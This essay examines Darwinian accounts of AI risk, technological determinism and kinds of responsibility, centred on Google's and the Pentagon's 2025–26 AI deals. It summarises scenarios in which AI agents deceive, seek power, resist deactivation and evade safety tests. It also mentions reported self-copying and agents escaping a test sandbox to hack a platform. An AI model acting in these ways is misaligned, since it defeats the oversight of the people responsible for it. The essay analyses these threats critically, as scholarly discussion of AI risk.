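# Evolutionary accounts of AI risk, technological determinism and responsibility

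## Natural selection, technological determinism and kinds of responsibility

Evolutionary accounts of AI risk explain the dangers of artificial intelligence by natural selection. Companies, armies and AI systems compete, and whatever spreads best becomes common, whether or not it is good for people. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has made this argument. Two older debates bear on such accounts. Historians and philosophers of technology debate technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Moral philosophers debate who is responsible when many people together cause a result that few of them wanted, including who is to blame and who should remedy it.

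### One event, two descriptions

In 2018 Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. The promise followed an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense that Google then chose not to renew, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise from its AI principles, AFP reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

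A year later the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, over Anthropic's restrictions on military use. Officials labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred it. On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement for classified military work while some of its researchers protested, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The contract is not public, but Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives its scope as "any lawful government purpose", based on one unnamed source. Within days the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with a group of companies, now eight, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude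 on the classified networks.

The Darwinian framing describes AI development as variation, inheritance and differential spread, so it explains outcomes by selection rather than by any one decision. In this case, the AI systems on offer to the US military differed in how much their developers forbade. The military adopted systems with fewer restrictions and dropped the one with more, so less restricted systems spread.

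The same events can also be described as a series of decisions. Google's leaders removed a restriction they had placed on themselves, and nearly fifteen months later they signed a contract that the restriction would have made awkward, if not impossible. Defense officials chose to treat a supplier's safety terms as grounds for excluding it.

Both descriptions are true but incomplete. The statement that less restricted systems spread is an example of agentless language, wording that reports a result without saying who brought it about. It leaves out who chose the selection criteria, and somebody did choose them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a document, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, in which the military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The document is evidence that a customer asked for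 a trait close to the one that spread, though not that OpenAI agreed to supply it.

The second description leaves out something different. Someone who knows only what Google's leaders did might attribute it to their character, but would then have trouble explaining why seven other companies reached agreements with the same department. They also wouldn't see that Anthropic lost its place on the networks for keeping its restrictions.

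In its own explanation, Google emphasized competitive pressure and left out what it had done. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, refers to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and sets out three new tenets, but does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

### The three conditions for natural selection

Whether the first description deserves the name of selection depends on what selection requires. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard answer. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

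1. Variation: individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential spread: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. None of them refers to genes, and Lewontin says outright that the inheritance may be cultural. This lets other writers apply the scheme to machines and firms.

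Interchangeable parts are an example of selection in technology. Some makers filed each piece of a mechanism to fit its neighbours, while others cut every piece to a common pattern so that any copy would fit (variation). Workshops taught their method to the next generation of workers (inheritance). The two methods fared differently in different countries. Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, recounts that the system of interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but became established in neither because governments took no interest and the market did not encourage it. It succeeded in America, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. The method was the same in all three countries, but the selection environment differed. For AI, that environment consists of the laws, markets, contracts and rivalries that determine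 which systems and developers succeed.

A laboratory result in Lewontin's article makes the point with numbers. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA molecules in a simple mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Start with equal amounts, and after 41 minutes the ordinary type has doubled ten times and the mutant about twenty. If raw materials hold out, the mutant then outnumbers the ordinary type by

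$$2^{20.5-10} = 2^{10.5} \approx 1{,}450 \text{ to } 1.$$

Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so their proportions would have stayed equal. The mutant's advantage therefore depended on the chemical as much as on the molecule itself.

Lewontin also observed that selection does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. For AI, this means that ending rivalry over some resource would not by itself end selection. Lewontin also cautioned in 1970 that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection among units other than individual organisms, but almost no direct evidence for it. Writers who apply his scheme to companies need to provide such evidence too.

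The Pentagon case only partly meets the conditions for natural selection. The systems varied and spread at different rates, but inheritance is doubtful, because a developer's next model keeps the restrictions of the last only if people decide to keep them. In 2025 Google's leaders rewrote its rules before any less restricted rival had displaced the company, whereas an organism cannot rewrite its genes. The case therefore combines selection, in which a customer replaced one supplier with others, with something closer to foresight, in which a company changed itself to suit the environment its leaders saw or expected.

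### Technological determinism

Technological determinists claim that technical change follows its own course and that it causes social change. The standard text in the debate is a line from Karl Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), in which he writes that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Taken alone, the line implies that machines create social classes. Scholars dispute whether Marx held this view, and Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, objects that the determinist reading rests on isolated quotations.

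Heilbroner, an economist, took the line at face value and divided it into two questions. The first was whether technology develops in a fixed order, and he thought it roughly did. His evidence was that inventors often reach the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps, and scientists can say in general terms what will be possible decades ahead. He explained this order by two constraints. A society cannot build what nobody yet understands, or what its workshops are unable to make. Hero of Alexandria had a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful engine needs large iron cylinders of tolerable accuracy, and therefore a metalworking industry. Many centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. Heilbroner did not regard any of this as proof, and he admitted that it is easy to look back on a sequence and call it necessary.

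Heilbroner also asked whether technology determines the social order, and he thought Marx was about half right. A steam-powered factory needs workers in one place on one timetable, with managers over them. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as capitalism and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written "industrial manager". He concluded that technological determinism itself belongs to a particular period, when technology looks like an outside force because markets have released it and "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". With enough public control, he thought, technology would seem less like an outside force.

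A decade later, the political theorist Langdon Winner examined why people so often feel that technology has escaped their control. His *Autonomous Technology* (1977) treated "technics-out-of-control" as a theme in political thought. One process he described is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have, even though no machine has a will of its own.

Writers commonly separate hard from soft determinism. Hard determinism holds that technology alone determines what a society becomes. Soft determinism, which Heilbroner settled for, holds that technology strongly influences society, but that laws, prices and customs also influence technology. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, argue that technological and social determinism form a continuum rather than a dichotomy. That seems right, since few people who have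 studied a particular machine take either extreme position. According to the summary of Merritt Roe Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally find that these are social products, open to democratic control.

Hard and soft differ in strength. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist and a contributor to the same collection, sorted determinist claims by kind instead, and found three:

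- **Law-like.** Given the state of technology and the laws of nature, only one course of events is possible, whatever people want. Applied to the Pentagon case, the claim would be that capable AI was bound to reach classified networks without its developers' restrictions, even if every official and executive had wished otherwise.
- **Norm-based.** Technology governs because people have come to treat efficiency and productivity as sufficient reasons and no longer weigh others against them. An executive who thinks "there is a global competition" settles the question of a weapons pledge has reasoned in this way.
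- **Unintended consequences.** Technology has effects that nobody planned or could have controlled. A model that engineers built for office work and web search turns out to be useful for choosing targets, for instance.

Bimber reserved the word "determinism" for the first, law-like kind. The restriction is useful because the other two leave people plenty to do, such as arguing with a norm or watching for side effects and acting on them. Much loose talk of AI's unstoppable course implies the law-like claim but offers evidence only for the norm-based one. Belief in determinism may itself affect what happens. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), hold that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

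### Conditional and unconditional inevitability

"Inevitable" has two meanings that people seldom distinguish. An outcome is conditionally inevitable if it will happen as long as stated conditions persist, but changing them could prevent it. For example, the resistant RNA was certain to take over while the chemical stayed in the mixture, but an experimenter could have stopped it by leaving the chemical out. An outcome is unconditionally inevitable if it will happen whatever anyone does now, like the return of Halley's Comet in 2061.

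Few claims about society are unconditional in the way that predictions about a comet are. Lewontin's law of change opens with the condition "while they hold", and even Heilbroner's fixed sequence applied only to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology". In the Pentagon case, the corresponding claim is that suppliers who accept any lawful use will displace suppliers who do not, for as long as the department buys on those terms. A handful of officials control that condition. The president said in April 2026 that Anthropic was "shaping up", and Martin took the remark as a sign that the administration might reverse the blacklisting.

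No single AI company can rewrite the Pentagon's terms, so each company can easily mistake the outcome for one that nobody can prevent. But Congress could rewrite the terms, and perhaps the suppliers could too if they all refused them together. Anyone who claims that an outcome is inevitable should therefore specify the conditions it depends on and who can change them.

### Three kinds of responsibility

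"Responsible" is just as ambiguous. People are causally responsible for a result if their acts helped to produce it. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable for what one has done, as in blame or legal liability. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help change a situation, whether or not one is to blame for it.

In the Pentagon case, different kinds of responsibility fall on different parties. The people causally responsible include the officials who wrote the terms and excluded Anthropic, the executives who signed, and, further back, every engineer whose work went into the models. But people can be causally responsible without deserving blame. An engineer who improved a general-purpose model in 2022 contributed to what the military received in 2026, but it would be harsh to blame someone who worked under the company's public promise not to build weapons.

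Blame applies more narrowly. Alex Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside the company, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that "powerful people and institutions" failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure. Even if Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all wrong to supply the military on such terms, the charge of breaking a promise applies only to Google's leaders. Microsoft and Amazon signed with the same department but had made no comparable pledge.

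People who took no part in this also have a duty to change it. Members of Congress were not parties to the contracts, but they can pass laws that would limit every supplier. Employees also have some power, though less. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 and first worked on AI to route power through the electrical grid. Although nobody had accused her of anything, she stopped work in protest the day after Google announced the contract, resigned that October and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

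Because the three kinds of responsibility can exist separately, an argument about one may not affect the others. Proof that Google's leaders had almost no room to refuse would weaken the case for blaming them, but it would not relieve Congress of its responsibility.

### The positions and the questions between them

Critics of the Darwinian framing say it makes certain decisions look inevitable and draws attention away from the companies and governments that made them. Its defenders say it offers a structural explanation, which explains actions by the constraints of a position rather than the character of whoever holds it. In their view, this reveals pressures that anyone in the same position would face, especially military and economic competition. On a third view, AI's course is fixed and nobody is at fault for building it.

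They differ on four questions: whether selection implies inevitability, and if so, which kind; whether actors under the same pressure in fact behave alike; whether pressure excuses those who give in to it; and whether word choice changes whom people blame.

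## How much the Darwinian accounts of AI say is inevitable

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives the fullest Darwinian account of AI risk in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He claims that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, he argues, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

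An agent is "selfish" in the technical sense used here if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and a program that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job often is too. Because the definition covers some ordinary software, a forecast of selfish AI isn't necessarily a forecast of catastrophe.

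### From competition to lost control

Hendrycks presents the argument as a story about the future. It has four steps:

1. Companies and governments fit AI agents to their own purposes. Some attach a rule such as "don't break the law", while less responsible companies settle for "don't get caught breaking the law".
2. People delegate more. At first they check the agents' work, but after months without an error they stop checking to save effort. Later they hand over vague goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
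3. Less restricted agents do better because they have more options. Firms adopt or copy them, and the agents that spread are the ones that deceive, gather power and resist deactivation.
4. Human control shrinks. People cannot easily switch off agents that run power grids or financial systems, and AIs that design their own successors could pass through several generations in minutes.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Customers may prefer an agent that cannot cheat them, just as they prefer a bank with auditors, even though an agent that is free to break the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. Governments can also influence the outcome, because in one version of Hendrycks's weaker rule the agent may risk getting caught "if the fines do not exceed the profits". If legislators set fines high enough, the third step fails, at least for offences that investigators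 can detect.

Hendrycks takes his evidence from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could read. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and what it learned is much harder for people to inspect. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated and discovered only after release. Competition can clearly lead people to give up some understanding of the systems they build. The history is weaker evidence for the third step, though, because AlphaZero's success did not come from having fewer ethical constraints than Deep Blue.

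### Who acts in each passage

The story leads to the unqualified forecast that, after the early stages, "we humans will have little control over shaping AI". Hendrycks introduces the story as speculative and "far from certain", although shortly before that he calls it the realistic one of two stories. The outcome sounds more certain in some sentences than in others, and the grammatical subject changes with the certainty.

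| Passage | Grammatical subject | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "We have voluntarily given up this control" | People | None needed, since the sentence is about the past; competition is the stated reason |
| "humans will cede more and more decision-making" | People | None in the sentence |
| "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency" | Oversight, with no mention of who removes it | None in the sentence |
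| "Some designs will spread while others will perish" | Designs | None in the sentence |
| "coordination could prevent competitive struggles and thwart natural selection" | Coordination | Explicit |
| "We therefore strongly urge corporations and nations" | The author, addressing those who can act | Explicit: without cooperation, competition will produce selfish AIs |

Hendrycks makes people the subjects of his sentences when he describes what has already happened or recommends what to do next. In much of the forecast that comes between, the subjects are designs, oversight and natural selection, so the forecast mentions few people who could have done otherwise.

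His most important unsupported inference is in his conclusion. He writes that evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which is a sound conditional claim, since the conditions are Lewontin's. He then infers that the only open question is how intense the pressure will be, "rather than whether catastrophic risk factors will emerge at all". This doesn't follow, because Lewontin's conditions guarantee that some kinds of AI will become more common than others, but not that those kinds will be dangerous.

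The claim that comes closest to unconditional inevitability is in an appendix, where Hendrycks writes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable". Misalignment here means a mismatch between an AI's behaviour and what people want from it. He attaches no condition to the claim, and his reason is that evolutionary forces never stop acting. But he is contrasting his view with one on which any misalignment means doom, and "some amount" may be an amount people can live with.

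Elsewhere he rejects fatalism. Now that people know about the process, he writes, "it is possible to escape and thwart Darwinian logic". He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation and to negotiate treaties as they did for nuclear weapons. He is also alarmed that some people regard an AI takeover as "natural, inevitable, or even desirable". His examples include Google's co-founder Larry Page, as the physicist Max Tegmark described his views, and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He mostly disputes that a takeover would be desirable, arguing that evolution left humans with an appetite for sugar and fat that now makes them ill, and that it locks species into wasteful arms races. He responds to the claim that a takeover is inevitable mainly by proposing remedies rather than by arguing against it.

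One remedy is cooperation among countries and companies on a scale that Hendrycks calls unprecedented. An outcome that only such cooperation can prevent is hard to avoid, but not inevitable. Hendrycks illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical war. Commanders estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AIs if they give them more autonomy, and certain defeat if they hold back while the enemy does not. They may well take the risk, even though it could end in human extinction. But their decision depends on what they expect the enemy to do. If each side could verify that the other was holding back, restraint would no longer mean defeat.

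### The essay in TIME

Two months after the paper, Hendrycks made the case to a general audience in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023). It begins with a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant, monitors it carefully, notices that businesses with tighter limits on AI are falling behind, and gives it more power. But at the decisive moments, when the AI gets "promoted" and "receives less oversight", the article doesn't say who promoted it or reduced the oversight.

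In the essay, Hendrycks states without conditions that companies that resist these trends "don't stand a chance", which is a stronger claim than most in the paper. Yet a few paragraphs later he writes that "we have a say" in what AI agents will be like, and near the end that "we are still in command". These statements can all be true if the first is about a single company and the others are about people acting together through governments. Hendrycks doesn't draw that distinction, and an executive could take the first statement as a reason not to resist.

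The essay ends by saying that once people hand over control, they will not get it back. This sets a deadline, and the paper's phrase "after the early stages" implies one too. On this view, the outcome is conditional now and will become close to unconditional later. A reader who misses the timing could mistake a description of the later period for one of the present.

### What selection guarantees

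Hendrycks supports his use of Darwin beyond biology with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z) + \operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Let $z$ be how willing an AI agent is to break rules, and $w$ the number of successors it leaves. A bar marks an average, and $\Delta$ marks a change. The covariance term is positive if agents that are more willing to break rules leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term covers differences between an agent and its successors, such as those developers introduce by retraining.

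The selection environment, not the equation, determines whether the covariance is positive. If customers drop agents that break rules, the covariance is negative and rule-breaking declines. If developers retrain every new version to be stricter, the last term can cancel an advantage that rule-breakers have in the market. The equation holds in all these cases because it is an accounting identity.

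Even in a fixed environment, only some results of selection repeat. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day he and his colleagues moved a hundredth of each population into fresh broth with the same small amount of glucose. All twelve adapted, and after 50,000 generations the bacteria grew on average about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor.

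The broth also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation*, reported that one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability by generation 31,500. The researchers then thawed samples from earlier in that population's history and let the bacteria evolve again. Trillions of cells from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users, but bacteria from later generations sometimes did, apparently because an earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve.

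A change of environment made the rare result common. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew the bacteria under conditions that strongly favored citrate use and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within a dozen generations.

So how safely we can predict that selection will produce a trait depends on the trait and the conditions. Hendrycks expects traits such as appearing useful, avoiding deactivation and seeking power to recur among AIs, as eyes and camouflage recur among animals. Appearing useful will probably recur, because nearly every buyer pays for it. Whether power-seeking will is less clear, since some buyers will pay for an agent that takes initiative and others will get rid of it. Lenski also grew his bacteria in the same broth for decades, whereas legislators and customers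 can change the conditions that AI developers face.

### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this tells us much. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest Darwinian cases, small random variations pass from parents to offspring and nobody directs the process. AI development differs because companies copy ideas from their rivals as well as from their own earlier products, engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and people choose which systems to build and release.

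Boudry and Friederich regard the last difference as the most important and compare it to domestication. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but for generations people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection": he shows that AI meets the minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant, but they reply that it makes "all the difference" to predictions about which traits will spread.

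Biologists usually judge whether an animal is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 copied itself and competed in the wild. An AI would become feral if it began to copy itself without human supervision. If the copies also varied, blind selection could begin.

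Boudry and Friederich do not think market competition makes selection blind either. Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers fear crashes, regulators set standards and courts award damages. Hendrycks cites the same industry as a success of regulation, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over twenty years. Both sides agree that competition can make a technology safer under the right rules, but it is uncertain whether AI will get such rules. Companies that buy AI agents may also have less reason to demand safety than airline passengers do, because the agents may harm other people instead.

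The domestication argument is a persuasive objection to Hendrycks's inference, but it offers limited comfort. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous, as a fighting dog is. If a military breeds AI for lethality, the result is both domesticated and lethal. The Pentagon acted as a would-be breeder when it requested a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Describing such a case as domestication at least makes clear that someone is selecting the traits, which "less restricted systems spread" does not.

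They endorse Hendrycks's conclusion only as a conditional, that if AIs reproduced on their own and competed over many generations, selfish and dangerous ones would probably emerge. They see no compelling reason to expect that market competition will lead there. They also suggest, tentatively, that blind natural selection is becoming less important on Earth as intelligence grows. That extrapolation deserves as much caution as Hendrycks's, because the control past breeders gained over dogs and wheat doesn't show that future breeders will keep control over something cleverer than themselves.

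### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even among very simple systems. Intelligence is not required, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

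Müller and his colleagues think AI could cross the line from domesticated to feral more easily than animals can. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits that had no bearing on control, such as milk yield. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour variants that can evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

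The antibiotic comparison is partly circular because it takes for granted that an AI model that evades a safety test will have successors. Bacteria reproduce without anyone's help, so a rare resistant cell soon has descendants. An AI model that evades one safety test has successors only if its developers build on it or if it can copy itself. Selection for escape is therefore a much greater threat once self-copying systems exist.

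Boudry makes a similar objection in *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a letter to the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers judge a complex model by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. A model that deceives people could then acquire the means to replicate, which could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability but think it makes the transition possible.

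In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry is not persuaded by the point about testing, because breeders judged dogs by visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. He also doubts that today's chatbots deceive in the biological sense, since a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That inference is too quick, because developers train models partly on human approval and, as Hendrycks points out, a model that only appears useful may also win approval. Developers fully control this kind of selection, yet it can still produce a trait they did not want.

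Commenters on Boudry's post raised a recent incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These agents escaped, but to count as feral by the test of reproduction, they would also have had to keep copying themselves beyond anyone's control. Boudry takes that possibility seriously enough to endorse a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

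The language of natural selection fits some cases better than others. When a company trains, releases and retires its own models, the company's choices explain the outcome better than selection does, even if competition explains those choices. If programs copied themselves and survived by avoiding deletion, the Darwinian description would fit almost without adjustment. Models that anyone can download, alter and pass on fall between the two, because a person makes each copy but no single person or company directs the whole process.

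According to *Evolvable AI*, self-improving systems could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, selection acts among existing variants; in Lamarckian evolution, later systems inherit learned improvements; and in agent-directed evolution, the AI agents themselves decide where to search for improvements. Humans could lose control in the agent-directed case without any blind selection, so an argument that AI will not evolve blindly does not show that people will stay in charge.

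Regulators would also need a way to tell when a system was moving from one scenario to the other. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction useful but say it will be hard to apply in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Without such thresholds, a developer could still call itself a breeder after it had lost control of its system.

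### Where the condition gets lost

None of these authors claims that AI will displace humans whatever anyone does, but they differ on the conditions under which it would. For Hendrycks, the condition is continued competition without enough safeguards, which governments and companies could change together. For Müller and his colleagues, it is incomplete control over AI reproduction. For Boudry and Friederich, the danger depends on AI going feral, and they are the most consistent in saying that it is conditional. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry writes that selection among AIs "does not, by itself, imply" that they will become selfish or dangerous.

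The condition is easier to miss in material for a wide audience. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release, Steels calls it "inevitable" that AI development will tap into the power of evolution. The release gives no condition for this prediction about what developers will do. Szathmáry's warning in the same release, that AI may replace or dominate humans, begins "If we fail to act". A hurried reader could easily overlook that only the first is presented as inevitable.

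TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* has "inevitable" in its headline and "AI will evolve past human controls" in its opening summary. The qualifications come much later: Szathmáry's "if", the recommendation to keep control of reproduction, and a remark that the study is "a warning, not a prediction". Anyone who read only the summary would have been told that human controls will fail, but not that the researchers were asking for stronger ones.

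Hendrycks's title has the same problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is a plain statement in the present tense, and many more people will see it than will read the page where he says that coordination could thwart natural selection.

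## The charge that the framing hides the companies and governments that decide

Losing the condition can do practical harm. Someone who thinks AI will escape human control whatever anyone does has no reason to ask which executives or officials could prevent it. Critics say that talk of selection and inevitability encourages this attitude. Their charge has four premises:

1. The accounts use agentless language.
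2. Readers come to see the outcome as inevitable.
3. Readers pay less attention to the particular people who make the decisions.
4. Those people face less pressure to act differently or to answer for what they have done.

Close reading can establish the premise about language. It can't establish the other three, which concern what happens after someone has read the text.

Most of the critics who support part of this argument are writing about subjects other than evolution: chief executives' essays, the marketing of deep learning, scenarios of gradual decline, and predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Their objections apply to Hendrycks only as far as his writing shares the features they object to.

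### Sentences without people

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks most closely at wording. He compares two essays that AI company chief executives published in the autumn of 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay is sweeping and about a thousand words long. Amodei's is ten times as long and full of qualifications, but Barkett finds the same devices in both. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits risks without changing his forecast, and makes his company seem necessary without describing it as a business.

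Barkett's best example is Altman's phrase "deep learning worked". Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, succeeded after years in which researchers disagreed about methods and investors chose what to fund. The phrase presents that success as a plain fact and leaves out the disagreements and choices. Barkett calls the phrase a passive construction, but the verb is active and its subject is a technique. Hendrycks's "Some designs will spread while others will perish" also has active verbs and no people.

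In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call the general fault "sociotechnical blindness", which means looking at an AI system and overlooking the people who design and deploy it. They also blame confusion over the word "autonomy". Engineers call a program autonomous if it operates without step-by-step human direction, but the public may take the word to mean that the program chooses its own goals. They were writing about fear of uncontrollable AI in general, but their objection fits parts of Hendrycks's TIME essay, such as the AI assistant that gets "promoted".

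The premise about language is therefore true of much of Hendrycks's forecast, though not of his recommendations.

### Scenarios without opponents

People can also be missing from a forecast's plot, regardless of how its sentences are worded. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this complaint about two scenarios in which humanity loses control of its affairs slowly, without a sudden takeover by machines.

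*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. In its scenario, that need shrinks as AI replaces human labour and thought, and deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken too. Of the critics' targets, it is the closest to Hendrycks's work, because its account of culture is openly evolutionary.

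The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes the other scenario in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In her account, many smaller harms accumulate, including manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Each harm leaves society less able to absorb the next, until society collapses. She compares the process to a frog in slowly heating water.

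Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, meaning effects that reinforce their own cause. For example, automation could put people out of work and so reduce their political influence, and governments would then do even less to restrain automation. But the same workers could also organise, win protective rules and slow automation down, and Jedlička says the scenarios make no allowance for such negative feedback. He considers them technologically deterministic because they show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

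He lists several processes that could change the course of events:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not the belief is accurate. Layoffs may provoke a movement against AI even if bad management caused them.
- **Mobilisation.** Beliefs can turn into organised movements, which provoke opposing ones. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, confronting "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work to it.
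- **Lock-in.** Early decisions can be hard to reverse. A British law of 1846 settled a commercial war over the width of railway tracks, and AI companies' early choices about training and openness may last in a similar way.
- **Divergence between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different institutions, so AI is unlikely to spread through them at one speed.
- **Attachment and resentment.** Some people will bond with AI companions, while others will feel that such systems threaten their freedom and resist them.

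His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines. More recent ones include the Writers Guild of America's strike over AI in 2023, hunger strikes against AI development, and attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. From these he develops the idea of a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to an expected superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before superhuman AI exists, in which case predicting superhuman AI would help to prevent it.

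Kulveit and colleagues are less guilty of the omission than Jedlička suggests. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protest, companies that lobby governments, and the checks that economic, cultural and political institutions place on one another. They argue that AI weakens the means of resistance. A strike has little force against an employer who no longer needs workers, and a government with automated security forces has less to fear from protesters. Jedlička knows the argument about security forces but thinks the paper treats conflict only in passing.

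The main disagreement is about timing. Jedlička's loop can operate if people resist while employers and governments still need them. If they wait until machines can replace them, Kulveit and his colleagues are probably right that resistance will fail. Jedlička's history doesn't show which is more likely, since he acknowledges that the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect. He also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

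Kulveit and his colleagues do mention decision-makers, who they argue will face pressure to rely less on people, with those who resist being "displaced" by those who do not. But, like Hendrycks's line that companies that resist "don't stand a chance", this may be true of one company acting alone without being true of companies all bound by the same law. Kulveit and his colleagues also discuss how to reduce the risk, and they conclude by treating the danger as one that people can still navigate, so their forecast is conditional.

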